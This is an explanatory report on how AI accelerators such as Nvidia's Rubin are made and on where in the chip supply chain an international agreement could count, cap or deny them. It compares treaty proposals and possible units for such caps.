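# Where in the chip supply chain AI accelerators can be counted and capped

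## How an AI accelerator is made and who makes it

An AI accelerator is a processor designed for the matrix arithmetic of AI, and it does many thousands of multiplications and additions at once. The best-known kinds are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, named for their original use) and Google's TPUs. The largest data centres hold hundreds of thousands of accelerators. People who work on AI policy call the computing power of these chips "compute". A developer's supply of compute limits how large a model it can train and how many users it can serve.

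A compute agreement would be an international agreement that limits how much AI computing power its parties build or use. It would require knowing how many accelerators exist, and finished chips are hard to count. Each is about the size of a hand, ships in a crate with others, and may end up in any of thousands of buildings, with an owner who has no reason to report it. Chip factories are easier to track because they are few, very large, and take years to build, so people who draft such agreements focus on manufacturing.

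One rough measure of "few" comes from Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, an economist's study of the industries that AI depends on. He uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which squares each firm's market share and adds up the results:

HHI = 10,000 × Σ sᵢ²

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration, a monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. US antitrust agencies treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Cloud computing, where many accelerators end up, scores 1,410. The markets for the parts and tools used to make accelerators score far higher, up to 10,000 for one kind of machine. The index measures concentration among firms, not factories, and one firm can run many plants, so it gives only a first indication of where accelerators could be counted and capped.

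An outsider might be able to count accelerators as factories make them, and perhaps limit their number, at five points in the supply chain: the machines that print the finest circuits, the factories that use those machines, the makers of a special kind of memory, the plants that join memory and processor, and the companies that design the chips. Khan (2021), in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, put the full sequence behind a chip at more than 1,000 steps in numerous countries. This section follows the main steps for one product, Nvidia's Rubin GPU, which reached customers in the second half of 2026.

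### The design and the order

Nvidia designs Rubin but owns no factory that could make it. Such a company is fabless, and a factory or firm that makes chips to other companies' designs is a foundry. Nvidia's engineers describe the circuit in software, check the description in simulation, and turn it into a layout, which is a set of geometric patterns, one or more for each layer of the chip. The software for this work, called electronic design automation (EDA), comes mainly from the American firms Synopsys and Cadence and the German-owned Siemens EDA. According to Akimitsu, the top three suppliers hold 74 percent of the market.

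Accelerator design is largely American too. Akimitsu credits one unnamed firm, which can only be Nvidia, with about 86 percent of AI accelerators. The figure rests on analysts' estimates, and he does not specify whether it is a share of revenue or of chips. Nvidia is followed by AMD, which also sells its chips, and by Google and Amazon, which design theirs mainly for their own data centres. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) covers these four companies, with estimates of the parts that go into their chips. Broadcom, another American company, helps cloud companies turn their designs into chips that a foundry can make.

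For Rubin, Nvidia buys memory from memory makers and processor wafers and packaging from a foundry, and it commits to these purchases far ahead. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), the company's supply and capacity commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the three months to late October 2026. Nvidia attributed the increase mainly to multi-year memory contracts.

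### Printing the wafer

The order for the processor goes to TSMC in Taiwan. According to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Packs 336 Billion Transistors*, TSMC makes Rubin's logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, on N3P. This is a version of TSMC's 3 nm process generation, a family of manufacturing processes that share a name in nanometres. The number once described a dimension on the chip but is now a label.

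Manufacturing starts with a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon 300 mm across. Five firms supply about 90 percent of these wafers, according to Akimitsu's figures. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, and a lithography scanner projects the pattern of one layer onto it through a plate called a mask or reticle. Other machines then etch the pattern into the surface or fill it with metal or insulator. The factory repeats this cycle for dozens of layers, which takes months.

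A chip's finest layers need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light. Its wavelength is 13.5 nm, so it can print finer lines than the 193 nm light of older deep-ultraviolet scanners, which still print the coarser layers. ASML, of the Netherlands, is the only company that sells EUV scanners. The EUV scanner market scores 10,000 on Akimitsu's index.

TSMC's market share depends on how the market is defined. The market research firm TrendForce put TSMC at 72.5 percent of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung of South Korea at 5.9 percent and SMIC of China at 5.4 percent (*Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26*, 2026). Counterpoint Research put TSMC at 73 percent for the same quarter. Zeng (2026), an analyst at IDC, expected 44 percent for the year in a broader market that includes companies that manufacture their own chips.

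None of these figures isolates the processes that accelerators use, since all of them include revenue from much older and cheaper chips. For accelerators, Epoch AI names TSMC as the maker of the logic wafers for all four American designers it follows. Akimitsu also places 92 percent of leading-edge logic manufacturing in Taiwan, but that figure comes from a 2021 source and may be out of date. According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), Intel and Samsung both brought 2 nm devices to market in the first quarter of 2026, ahead of TSMC. Those devices were for PCs and phones, but they mean that three companies in three countries can make chips on the newest process generation.

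### Testing and cutting the dies

A scanner exposes the wafer one rectangle at a time, and in the EUV machines that TSMC uses for 3 nm the rectangle measures at most 26 by 33 mm. This limits each die, the circuit that the factory later cuts from the wafer, to 858 mm². Rubin reaches this limit. The hardware site Wccftech describes two "reticle-sized" dies in each chip. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm², enough for 82 such dies if they tiled it perfectly, but rectangles can't fill a disc, so the real number is nearer 60.

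Many of those 60 have faults. Yield is the share of dies (or, later, of packages) that work, and large dies suffer most, because a speck of dust or a misprinted line ruins a larger piece of silicon. The simplest model assumes that defects fall at random over the wafer, so that

Y = e^(−A·D)

where A is the area of the die and D the number of defects per unit of area. Take 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a round number for illustration. A phone-sized die of 1 cm² then comes out perfect about 90 percent of the time, and a die of 8.58 cm² only about 42 percent of the time. Designers recover much of the loss by building in more arithmetic units than the finished product needs and switching off the faulty ones, so the usable share is well above the perfect share. How far above is something that foundries and their customers seldom publish.

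Test machines touch the contacts of each die with fine probes and record which dies work. A saw or laser then cuts the wafer apart, and the good dies go on to packaging.

Designers accept such large dies because data moves much faster, and with much less energy, between arithmetic units on one piece of silicon than between separate chips. Training a large model means splitting one calculation over thousands of chips that must keep exchanging results, so designers try to do as much of the work as they can on each chip. Rubin's two dies together hold 336 billion transistors, about 62 percent more than the previous generation, Blackwell, and a fast link inside the package lets software treat the pair as one processor.

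### High-bandwidth memory

An AI accelerator needs fast memory as well as fast arithmetic. A model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which the processor has to fetch from memory each time it uses them. The small amount of memory on the logic die cannot hold a large model, and ordinary memory modules on a circuit board are too slow. AI accelerators therefore typically use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory dies with vertical wires running through the silicon and a base die at the bottom that manages data transfer. Because a stack sits about a millimetre from the processor, it can have far more connections than a memory module across a circuit board.

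Each Rubin carries 288 GB of HBM4, the newest type of high-bandwidth memory, which delivers 22 terabytes per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. Even at that speed, the processor needs about 13 milliseconds to read its whole memory once. Wccftech counts eight sites for HBM on the package, so each stack holds 36 GB.

Tom's Hardware gives Rubin 35 quadrillion operations per second for training, in a format that uses about four bits for each number. At Rubin's memory speed, that is roughly 1,600 operations for every byte read. To produce one token (a word or piece of a word) for one user, however, the chip multiplies each weight once and adds once. A byte holds two four-bit weights, so the chip has only about four operations to do per byte, and on this simplified reckoning its arithmetic units would be idle more than 99 percent of the time. Operators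 reduce the idle time by handling hundreds of requests together, so that one read of the weights serves all of them, but each request also takes up memory for its own text so far. A faster processor would therefore gain little on this kind of work without faster and larger memory, and fast memory is of little use without a large processor beside it.

Three companies make nearly all HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Their shares in the second quarter of 2026 were 50, 33 and 18 percent, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). These add up to 101 because of rounding. SK Hynix had 64 percent a year earlier. Akimitsu's index for HBM, 4,174, matches the shares at the end of 2025, when SK Hynix had 57 percent. With the second-quarter 2026 shares, the index is about 3,900.

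Rubin is part of the reason for the shift. TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (June 2026) reports that Samsung was the first to complete HBM4 validation and begin shipments, and has a secure place on the Rubin platform, while a technical fault delayed SK Hynix's mass production to the third quarter. The order of the two Korean firms may well change again, but the market's reliance on Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron has been stable for longer, at least outside China.

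### The package, the final test and the server

A chip's package protects the silicon and connects it to a circuit board. In an AI accelerator, the package also joins the logic dies to the memory stacks. This takes advanced packaging, which connects several dies with wiring almost as fine as the wiring on a die. Conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections into the space, as Epoch AI explains. TSMC's version of advanced packaging is CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). TSMC sets the logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon that carries thousands of short connections between them, and then mounts the interposer on a substrate, a small board that routes power and signals to the outside.

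Earlier faults also become expensive at packaging. Rubin needs two logic dies and eight memory stacks, and one bad part among the ten can spoil the other nine. If each part had a 99 percent chance of being sound, about 10 percent of packages would contain a bad one. Manufacturers therefore test dies and stacks before assembly.

Using TrendForce's figures for 2025, Akimitsu estimates TSMC's share of this kind of packaging at about 90 percent. Most of the plants are in Taiwan. IDC's Zeng reports that TSMC has raised its target to 125,000 CoWoS wafers a month. These are interposer wafers, each with room for multiple packages. The target for 3 nm logic wafers is 165,000 a month.

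After packaging, machines give each finished chip a final test at operating speed and high temperature, reject those that fail and sort the rest by performance. Outside companies, known as OSATs (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test), do much of this work across the industry. The largest is ASE, of Taiwan. King Yuan Electronics, also Taiwanese, specializes in testing and works on Nvidia's chips.

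The chip then goes to a server manufacturer. Taiwanese companies, including Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, dominate here too, though they also have plants in Mexico, the United States and elsewhere. They mount the accelerators on boards with ordinary processors, networking chips and cooling, and build the boards into racks. The main Rubin product is the Vera Rubin NVL72, a liquid-cooled rack of 72 Rubin GPUs connected by fast links. Each rack contains 144 logic dies from TSMC and 576 stacks of memory. Nvidia announced on 17 November 2026 that the rack had shipped, and the Rubin platform had brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments.

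## Counting chips, capping output and denying access

An agreement could use a production step to count accelerators, cap their output, or deny them to a particular buyer. Proposals often mention these purposes together, and a single inspection or export licence can serve more than one. But a step that suits one purpose may be useless for the others.

Counting chips, capping output and denying access are separate controls. Inspectors at every plant that packages Rubin could count every chip, but that would not stop TSMC from doubling output the next year. The Dutch government could deny a country's chipmakers EUV scanners by forbidding ASML to ship them there, without knowing how many accelerators the rest of the world makes. A freeze on TSMC's output of 3 nm wafers would limit total production from those wafers, but accelerator output could still grow because TSMC also uses them for phone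 processors. If accelerators' share of the wafers rose from 30 percent before the freeze to 60 percent after it, the number of accelerators would double even though TSMC had obeyed the cap.

### What each function requires

To count accelerators, inspectors need a unit, a rule that separates accelerators from other chips, and records they can check. The rule is the least settled of the three. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a complete treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organization that wants a worldwide halt to the development of AI much smarter than people. They define AI chips as specialized circuits "designed primarily for AI computations" and say an annex would have to be more precise.

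Records matter because a factory could cheat without hiding a building, for example by listing good dies as faulty and secretly selling them. To prevent a similar trick later in the supply chain, Scher and colleagues would have inspectors treat every broken or surplus accelerator as a working one until an international body certifies its destruction. They point to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as an example of checks that do not rely on the operator's word. It has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals in nuclear facilities.

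A cap requires a count of whatever it limits, a quota, a body with the authority to set and divide that quota, and a way to stop the excess. Dividing the quota is the most political part, since a world limit on accelerators would make Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon compete for shares, along with governments. Stopping the excess is difficult because a fine doesn't remove chips that have already been made. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a worldwide "pause button" for very large training runs and compares its enforcement to taxation. Employers withhold some tax from wages in advance, and the tax office pursues the rest after an audit. Regulators could likewise license chips in advance, and seize illicit ones or fine their owners afterwards. For a production cap, the advance measures matter more. Wafers spend months in the factory,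 so inspectors who counted them on entry would learn of an overrun well before any chips were finished.

Whether a government can deny access depends mostly on whether the buyer has another willing supplier. ASML is the only maker of EUV scanners, so it alone could keep a country from buying new ones. A refusal by Micron to sell HBM would achieve little unless SK Hynix and Samsung also stopped selling it. The supplier also needs some control after the sale, because a buyer in a third country can resell a scanner or a chip. Scanners need spare parts and visits from engineers, so ASML keeps some control over a machine after delivery. An accelerator needs much less support, so its maker has little to withhold once the chip has reached the wrong owner.

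### Choosing a unit

Negotiators could define a limit in terms of wafers, logic dies, finished packages, gigabytes of HBM or computing speed. The choice affects what inspectors can see and how chipmakers can evade the limit.

Wafers are the easiest to count because they are all the same size and the factory already tracks each one through every machine. But they are also the furthest from the AI accelerators an agreement would limit. IDC puts TSMC's 3 nm target at 165,000 wafers a month, enough for nearly 5 million Rubins a month if every wafer carried Rubin dies and every die worked. Neither condition is close to true, so the wafer total gives only a very high upper limit on Rubin output.

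Dies are closer to the product, but inspectors would have to decide which dies to count. A wafer holds more dies than reach customers, and outsiders seldom know how many more, so someone could hide good dies in the difference.

The finished package is the natural unit to count, since it has passed its tests, does the computing and can carry a serial number. But counting packages happens late in production, when there is little time left to intervene. A cap on packages would also reward designers for putting more silicon into each one. A cap on logic dies is harder for designers to get around, because the lithography scanner limits the size of each die. Gigabytes of HBM could also be counted, but they don't directly measure the speed of the processor beside the memory.

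For that, negotiators could use total processing performance (TPP), which US export rules also use. It weights a chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it multiplies:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × MacTOPS × the bit length of the operation. MacTOPS is the number of trillions of multiply-accumulate operations the chip can do per second, and the 2 is there because each of these is a multiplication and an addition. Nvidia's H100, the 2022 accelerator that has become the usual basis for comparison, does 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates. Its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824, and Scher and colleagues define that much computing speed as one H100-equivalent.

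They chose this unit because they think operations per second matter more for AI training than any other property of a chip, including memory. Al Ramiah and colleagues also prefer thresholds in operations. They accept that memory speed and the links between chips affect what a cluster can do in practice, but find these measures too complex and variable for a clear trigger. They would keep them for secondary checks.

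TPP can still overstate the performance of a chip whose memory can't keep up with its arithmetic, as happens when Rubin serves one user at a time. The MIRI draft partly accounts for this by requiring monitoring of any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in either computing speed (a TPP of 253,184) or memory (1,280 GB). An owner could keep four Rubins without monitoring under the memory threshold alone, but the TPP threshold lowers that limit to one.

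Inspectors cannot see TPP on a factory floor, so they have to count packages and multiply by the speed the designer declares, perhaps after testing a few samples. Using TPP therefore still requires a physical count, and inspectors must also check whether the designer is honest about the speed.

### How a cap on chips loosens

Rubin performs 35 quadrillion four-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 140,000, or 8.8 H100-equivalents. The ratio is rough because the two chips' figures come from different number formats.

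A cap on the number of chips allowed each year does not limit the TPP of each chip, so the new computing capacity it permits grows as chips improve. A cap of one million chips a year would have allowed one million H100-equivalents when the H100 was the newest chip, and would allow 8.8 million with Rubin. Over the four years between the two products, the new capacity permitted each year would grow by more than 70 percent annually under the same cap.

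Caps in other units loosen at different rates. The last column below gives the computing capacity that a fixed cap allows if factories make only Rubins, relative to what it allowed when they made only H100s.

| Unit of the cap | One H100 | One Rubin | Capacity under the same cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packages | 1 | 1 | 8.8 times |
| Logic dies | 1 | 2 | 4.4 times |
| HBM | 80 GB | 288 GB | 2.5 times |
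| TPP | 15,824 | about 140,000 | unchanged |

A cap on wafers has much the same effect as a cap on logic dies, because both chips use dies near the largest size that a scanner can print. Of the caps on physical units, the memory cap weakens least as chips improve, because Nvidia has added a lot of memory, though more slowly than arithmetic performance. A chipmaker under a memory cap could give each processor less memory, so the 2.5 in the table may be too low for chips designed with the cap in mind.

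Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for numerical limits. Warships, like chips, differ from one another, and the treaty limited their displacement as well as their number.

The choice of unit also affects replacement. Under a yearly cap on new chips, the installed stock eventually levels off at the yearly output multiplied by the number of years a chip lasts. With a cap of one million chips a year and a five-year life, that is five million chips. The MIRI draft would allow yearly limits that leave room to replace aging chips and expand modestly. But an owner who replaces 1,000 H100s with 1,000 Rubins adds 7,800 H100-equivalents, so a replacement allowance makes sense only if it is measured in TPP.

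Even a cap in TPP loosens as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued for two years, the same training would take a ninth of the computation. No production rule can correct for this, which is one reason the MIRI draft also restricts research on AI algorithms.

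### What published proposals ask of factories

Counting is much more common in these proposals than capping. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight of them. Six call for tracking chip production, three for inspecting chip factories and two for capping output. The two with caps are the MIRI draft and the paper by Al Ramiah and colleagues. These counts depend on how Koopmanschap and Barten drew their categories. For example, they do not list the MIRI draft among the proposals with factory inspections, although the draft's Article VI has an international body monitor production facilities.

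Article VI is the most detailed of these production clauses. A Coalition Technical Body, the draft's equivalent of the IAEA, would monitor production from the fabrication of HBM and logic dies through testing, packaging and assembly, then track each new accelerator until its owner installs it in a declared data centre. Any factory where the body cannot do this, including one that keeps inspectors out, would have to stop making AI chips until monitoring is possible.

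The article allows, but does not require, an Executive Council to limit total yearly chip production. The Council's only members at first are the United States and China. The limit is meant to prevent any party from stockpiling chips and then leaving the agreement. The Council acts by consensus, so either country could block a limit. The clause contains no formula for dividing the total among companies or countries, which is the part of a cap most likely to cause disputes.

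Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, sales of AI chips between parties would have a presumption of approval. Sales of chipmaking equipment would not, and each would need the Council's consent. They reason that an accelerator is useful for only a few years, while a factory can make them for many, and they worry about a country that joins, builds its own supply chain and then withdraws. For countries outside the agreement, the presumption would be denial for both chips and equipment. Parties would even need authorization to sell those countries ordinary processors made on a 28 nm or newer process.

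TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips in Taiwan, which could not easily join such a treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest following the example of nuclear safeguards. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the agency and the United States.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) favour tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret data centres, because fewer than 20 facilities fabricate the most advanced AI chips, while there are tens of thousands of data centres. In their scheme, companies along the supply chain register their plants with a central verifier and document every transfer and storage of components, a practice known as chain of custody. Inspectors visit the factories, install cameras, interview staff and audit inventories to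 find undeclared capacity and chips made or shipped without authorization. Intelligence agencies and an international body also track major inputs, from raw materials to EUV scanners.

Scher and Thiergart rate factory inspections as highly feasible within a year. They rate tracking materials and parts as moderately feasible within one to three years, and doubt that the raw materials are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) rate the readiness of inspections as only medium, meaning that inspections would take significant effort to put into practice. The two ratings are closer than they look, because Scher and Thiergart assume political will on the scale of the American response to the September 11 attacks, with thousands of people doing the work. They also have low confidence in most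 of their estimates.

Barnett and colleagues describe two uses for inspections beyond counting. Inspectors could enforce a maximum number of chips, or make sure that a factory makes only authorized designs. The second rule would simplify identification, because inspectors would only have to check whether an unfamiliar die is on the authorized list, not whether it is an AI accelerator. That list would have to cover everything the factory makes, including phone processors.

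With less access, inspectors can still estimate a factory's maximum output. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest basing the estimate on the factory's floor area or its number of lithography machines. This doesn't show how many chips the factory actually made, and it works only for factories that inspectors know about. Wasil and colleagues name concealed manufacturing as the obvious way to evade it.

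Sorted by function, the measures look like this:

| Measure | Proposed by | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Register of plants and chain of custody | Scher and Thiergart | Counting |
| Factory inspections with inventory audits | Scher and Thiergart | Counting |
| Estimate from floor area or number of scanners | Wasil and colleagues | Counting, as an upper limit |
| Maximum number of chips | Barnett and colleagues | Capping |
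| Optional yearly limit on total production | Scher and colleagues | Capping |
| Halt where monitoring is not possible | Scher and colleagues | Capping, at zero |
| Authorized designs only | Barnett and colleagues | Denying access to the factory |
| Council consent for equipment sales | Scher and colleagues | Denying access |
| Shared export controls | Scher and Thiergart | Denying access |

Scher and Thiergart see no easy way to keep shared export controls working if a member later decides to break the agreement. A government could also end a chip count by expelling the inspectors, but the expulsion would at least warn everyone else.

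### Stopping production altogether

A complete halt is a cap set at zero, and it avoids most of the difficulties above. Nobody has to choose a unit or divide a quota, and faster chips do not raise the limit. Barnett and colleagues make the case for such a halt, which they call a chip production moratorium. They argue that rival states could easily check for themselves that nobody was making new cutting-edge chips. Signs such as satellite images and electricity use show whether a factory is running. Barnett and colleagues rate the technology for verifying a shutdown as ready, one grade above their rating for factory inspections.

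Measurement error is a large part of the difference between capping a factory's output and closing it, because a closed factory has no legitimate output that could hide extra chips. If a cap allowed 10 million accelerators a year and inspectors could measure output to within 2 percent, 200,000 chips could go undetected, which would amount to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents if they were Rubins.

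Barnett and colleagues also cite forecasts that AI computing capacity will grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030, and suggest that the hardware that dangerous AI would need may not exist yet. If so, halting chip production could delay such systems by decades, even without controls on existing chips. They acknowledge that this depends on how soon production stops. They were writing in mid-2025, and chipmakers have added a great deal of capacity since then.

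The same three researchers helped to write the MIRI draft, which would halt chip production only if monitoring it and preventing smuggling proved infeasible. The draft otherwise lets production continue because new chips would have large benefits in permitted uses. Koopmanschap and Barten also treat a halt as the worst case, but they consider it feasible because the world has only a handful of the relevant factories and suppliers.

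The main objection to the claim that a halt is simple also comes from the MIRI draft, in which Scher and colleagues concede that a ban on new AI chips would still need some monitoring of factories, to make sure that they make only other kinds of chip or have been decommissioned. How much monitoring depends on what the halt covers. If it covers only accelerators, TSMC's 3 nm plants would go on making phone processors, and satellite images would not show whether some of the wafers carry accelerators. Inspectors would have to go inside to check, as they would under a cap. If the halt covers every chip from the newest process generations, satellite monitoring would work, but the world would also stop getting new processors for phones and PCs. The trade-off would be milder at a production step used mostly for AI chips.

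Inspectors would also have to stay after a factory stopped production, because its owner might restart it. Under Article VI, monitoring ends only after the owner has decommissioned or converted the plant under supervision. Dismantling would also cause the longest delay for a government that broke the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that it might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure if countries had eliminated both the existing chips and the supply chain behind them.

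## Four tests for a place to enforce an agreement

Four properties decide whether a production step would make a good enforcement point, meaning a place where inspectors can check or apply an agreement's rules. One is how much the step serves AI.

AI-specificity is the share of a step's output that goes into AI accelerators. The number of facilities is how many buildings inspectors would have to cover. Observability is how accurately an outsider can learn what the step produces. Substitutability is how easily a buyer who loses access could get an equivalent elsewhere. The obvious measure of each property can mislead.

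### AI-specificity

The most detailed public figures come from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI. For each quarter of 2024 and 2025, it estimates Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon's use of HBM, CoWoS packaging, and wafers from the 3 nm and 5 nm process generations. In late November 2026, the data still ended with the last quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*.

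Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes three steps. The researchers first estimate how many chips of each type a company made, mainly from its revenue, and correct for unsold stock and for the weeks between manufacture and sale. They then work out what those chips required, allowing for waste. For wafers the formula is

wafers = chips ÷ (chips per wafer × share of dies that work × share of packages that work)

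The last term accounts for the good dies lost when a package fails. Finally, Epoch divides by the world's supply. It estimates wafer supply by dividing the revenue that TSMC reports for each process generation by an assumed price per wafer, about $20,000 at 3 nm. TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity, so Epoch relies on analysts' estimates. It measures HBM in dollars, against a market that Micron estimated at $35 billion for 2025.

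| Input | Four designers' share of supply, 2025 | Nvidia's share, 2025 | Part of the four designers' spending on components |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | about 90% | 69% | 60% |
| CoWoS packaging | about 87% | 59% | 16% |
| 3 nm and 5 nm wafers | about 10% | 7% | 13% |

The HBM share rose during the year and reached 97 percent in the fourth quarter. Other Epoch pages put the wafer share at 11 and 12 percent because they make different assumptions about timing and stock. These differences are far smaller than the gap between the wafer share, at about a tenth, and the HBM share, at nearly all.

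Epoch AI's figures for the four designers' share of CoWoS differ more. A short analysis puts the share for 2025 at over 90 percent, while Epoch AI gave roughly 80 to 85 percent when it launched the data explorer. The lower figure describes the months after TSMC added capacity. The four designers took 99 percent in the first quarter of 2025, then 83, 86 and 84 percent in the next three, or 87 percent for the year.

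The higher figure covers the whole year but compares it with a smaller supply. Packaging happens about eight weeks before a chip ships, so Epoch compared 2025 chips with packaging capacity from roughly November 2024 to November 2025. TSMC was adding capacity throughout, so this earlier period had fewer wafers, 580,000 to 625,000 compared with about 645,000 in the quarterly data. The four designers' roughly 560,000 wafers are 87 percent of the larger total and 90 to 97 percent of the smaller one. Epoch also treated unsold stock differently in the two estimates, but the difference in supply is enough to explain the gap.

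These shares probably understate how specific HBM and CoWoS are to AI. Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists Meta, Microsoft, Tesla and Huawei among the accelerator designers that Epoch does not track. Their use is counted under "Other", together with idle capacity and estimation errors. If a tenth of CoWoS capacity was idle in the last quarter of 2025, the four tracked designers' 84 percent share of capacity would have been 93 percent of actual output.

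A high share can also mislead, because it depends on how broadly the step is defined. Memory makers can use the same factory space for HBM or for ordinary memory. Figures in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) imply that HBM makes up about 9 percent of all memory demand in 2026, measured in bits, but roughly a quarter of the wafers, because it needs three to four times as much wafer area per bit. Inspectors who counted memory wafers instead of finished HBM stacks would therefore mostly count memory for PCs, phones and ordinary servers.

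### What a cap on a shared input does

AI-specificity matters most for a cap. Suppose a production step makes Q units a year and AI accelerators use a share s of them, or sQ. An agreement cuts total output by a fraction c, so (1 − c)Q remains. If AI companies outbid every other buyer, they can take all of it. Relative to their present use, that is

(1 − c)Q ÷ sQ = (1 − c)/s

If the agreement halves output (c = 0.5), AI companies could still use about 4.5 times as many wafers as they do now (s = 0.11), but only 0.56 times as much HBM (s = 0.9).

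| Capped input | AI's share (s) | Cut that AI could escape entirely | AI's maximum use after a 50% cut | Cut that would halve AI's use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm and 5 nm wafers | 0.11 | up to 89% | 4.5 times | 94.5% |
| CoWoS packaging | 0.87 | up to 13% | 0.57 times | 56.5% |
| HBM | 0.90 | up to 10% | 0.56 times | 55% |

A moderate wafer cap would take wafers from other buyers. If wafer output halved and AI companies kept their current supply, everyone else would lose 56 percent of their wafers. AI companies couldn't have expanded 4.5-fold in 2025 anyway, because each extra accelerator would have needed HBM and packaging, which were already scarce. The wafer cap would have added nothing to that limit.

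The formula assumes that AI companies win every bidding contest. If all buyers lost the same proportion instead, a 50 percent cut would halve AI's use of any input. More generally, if other buyers hold on to a fraction k of what they had, AI's use can reach

((1 − c) − k(1 − s))/s

For wafers, AI's use after a cut depends heavily on k. After a 50 percent cut, AI could use 2.5 times as many wafers as it does now if other buyers kept a quarter of theirs, but only half as many if they kept half. For HBM, the same change in k moves AI's use only from 0.53 to 0.5 of its present level. A cap on HBM would therefore have a fairly predictable effect on AI whoever won the bidding, unlike a cap on wafers.

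AI companies will probably win most contests for wafers. Akimitsu, the economist behind the concentration indices, derives a general rule that a small rise in an input's price raises a product's cost by that rise times the input's share of the cost. Wafers account for 13 percent of the four designers' component spending, so even a doubling of wafer prices would add only 13 percent to the cost of the parts. Chiam and colleagues, who write for the research firm SemiAnalysis, report that TSMC was giving AI customers clear priority over makers of consumer electronics in 2026. They estimate that moving a quarter of that year's 437,000 smartphone wafers on 3 nm to accelerators would produce about 0.7 million more Rubins, or about six per wafer. About 30 pairs of Rubin dies fit on a wafer, but the number of finished Rubins is lower, presumably because many dies fail and each Rubin needs other 3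 nm chips around it.

AI's priority isn't absolute. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) cites supply-chain sources who say that Nvidia and Apple still dominate TSMC's most advanced capacity, so at least one phone maker has kept its place. Memory makers have also had less reason to favour AI. Chiam and colleagues found that the profit margin on ordinary memory had risen close to or above the margin on HBM, and expected that HBM buyers would have to pay more before suppliers shifted more wafers to them.

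Governments could protect other buyers by reserving wafers for them. A wafer cap would then limit AI chip production much sooner, but inspectors would have to check that the reserved wafers were used for phone and PC processors.

### Number of facilities

The market-concentration indices Akimitsu compiled are a starting point. Dividing 10,000 by an index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same index.

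| Market | Largest share | Index | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design software | 74% (top three firms) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| HBM | 57% (SK Hynix) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1.0 |
| EUV scanners | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1.0 |

Akimitsu squares only the market shares of suppliers that his sources name, so his packaging score is 90 squared, or 8,100, which he treats as a minimum. The same method would give a score of at least 7,396 for AI accelerators, where he puts one firm's share at 86 percent.

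Concentrated supply does not by itself make a material useful for counting accelerators. China refines almost all gallium, a metal used in some chips, but an agreement could not count accelerators by tracking gallium, because a chip needs so little and the metal has many other uses.

A step run by one firm can also gain sites quickly. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in October 2026 that nearly 25 construction projects were under way, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese report on the call. Over the next few years the company plans 13 plants for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan and five or six abroad. Inspectors would have far more sites to cover, but a firm-level index would stay the same, or rise if rivals lost market share as TSMC expanded.

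A list of 3 nm plants would soon be out of date even if nobody built a new one, because existing plants can be converted. TrendForce (2026) names Fab 18 as TSMC's main 3 nm site, but Hardwareluxx's *Quartalszahlen bei TSMC* (2026) reports that the company also plans to convert 5 nm plants to 3 nm. A better measure would count the sites that make nearly all of the output and those that could switch to it within a year or so.

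For a treaty, the number of governments with authority over a step may matter more than the number of firms. Grouping the HBM makers by headquarters country raises the index from about 3,900 to about 7,100 on second-quarter 2026 shares, because SK Hynix and Samsung are both South Korean. Two governments would have to agree to inspections at the three companies, at least for plants in the companies' home countries.

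### Observability

One way to measure observability is to compare estimates that outsiders make by different methods. Epoch compared its revenue-based estimates for 3 nm wafers with those of SemiAnalysis, and its own were 4 to 13 percent higher in the four quarters of 2025. The two sets are close enough to show the scale of production, but not to enforce a tight cap.

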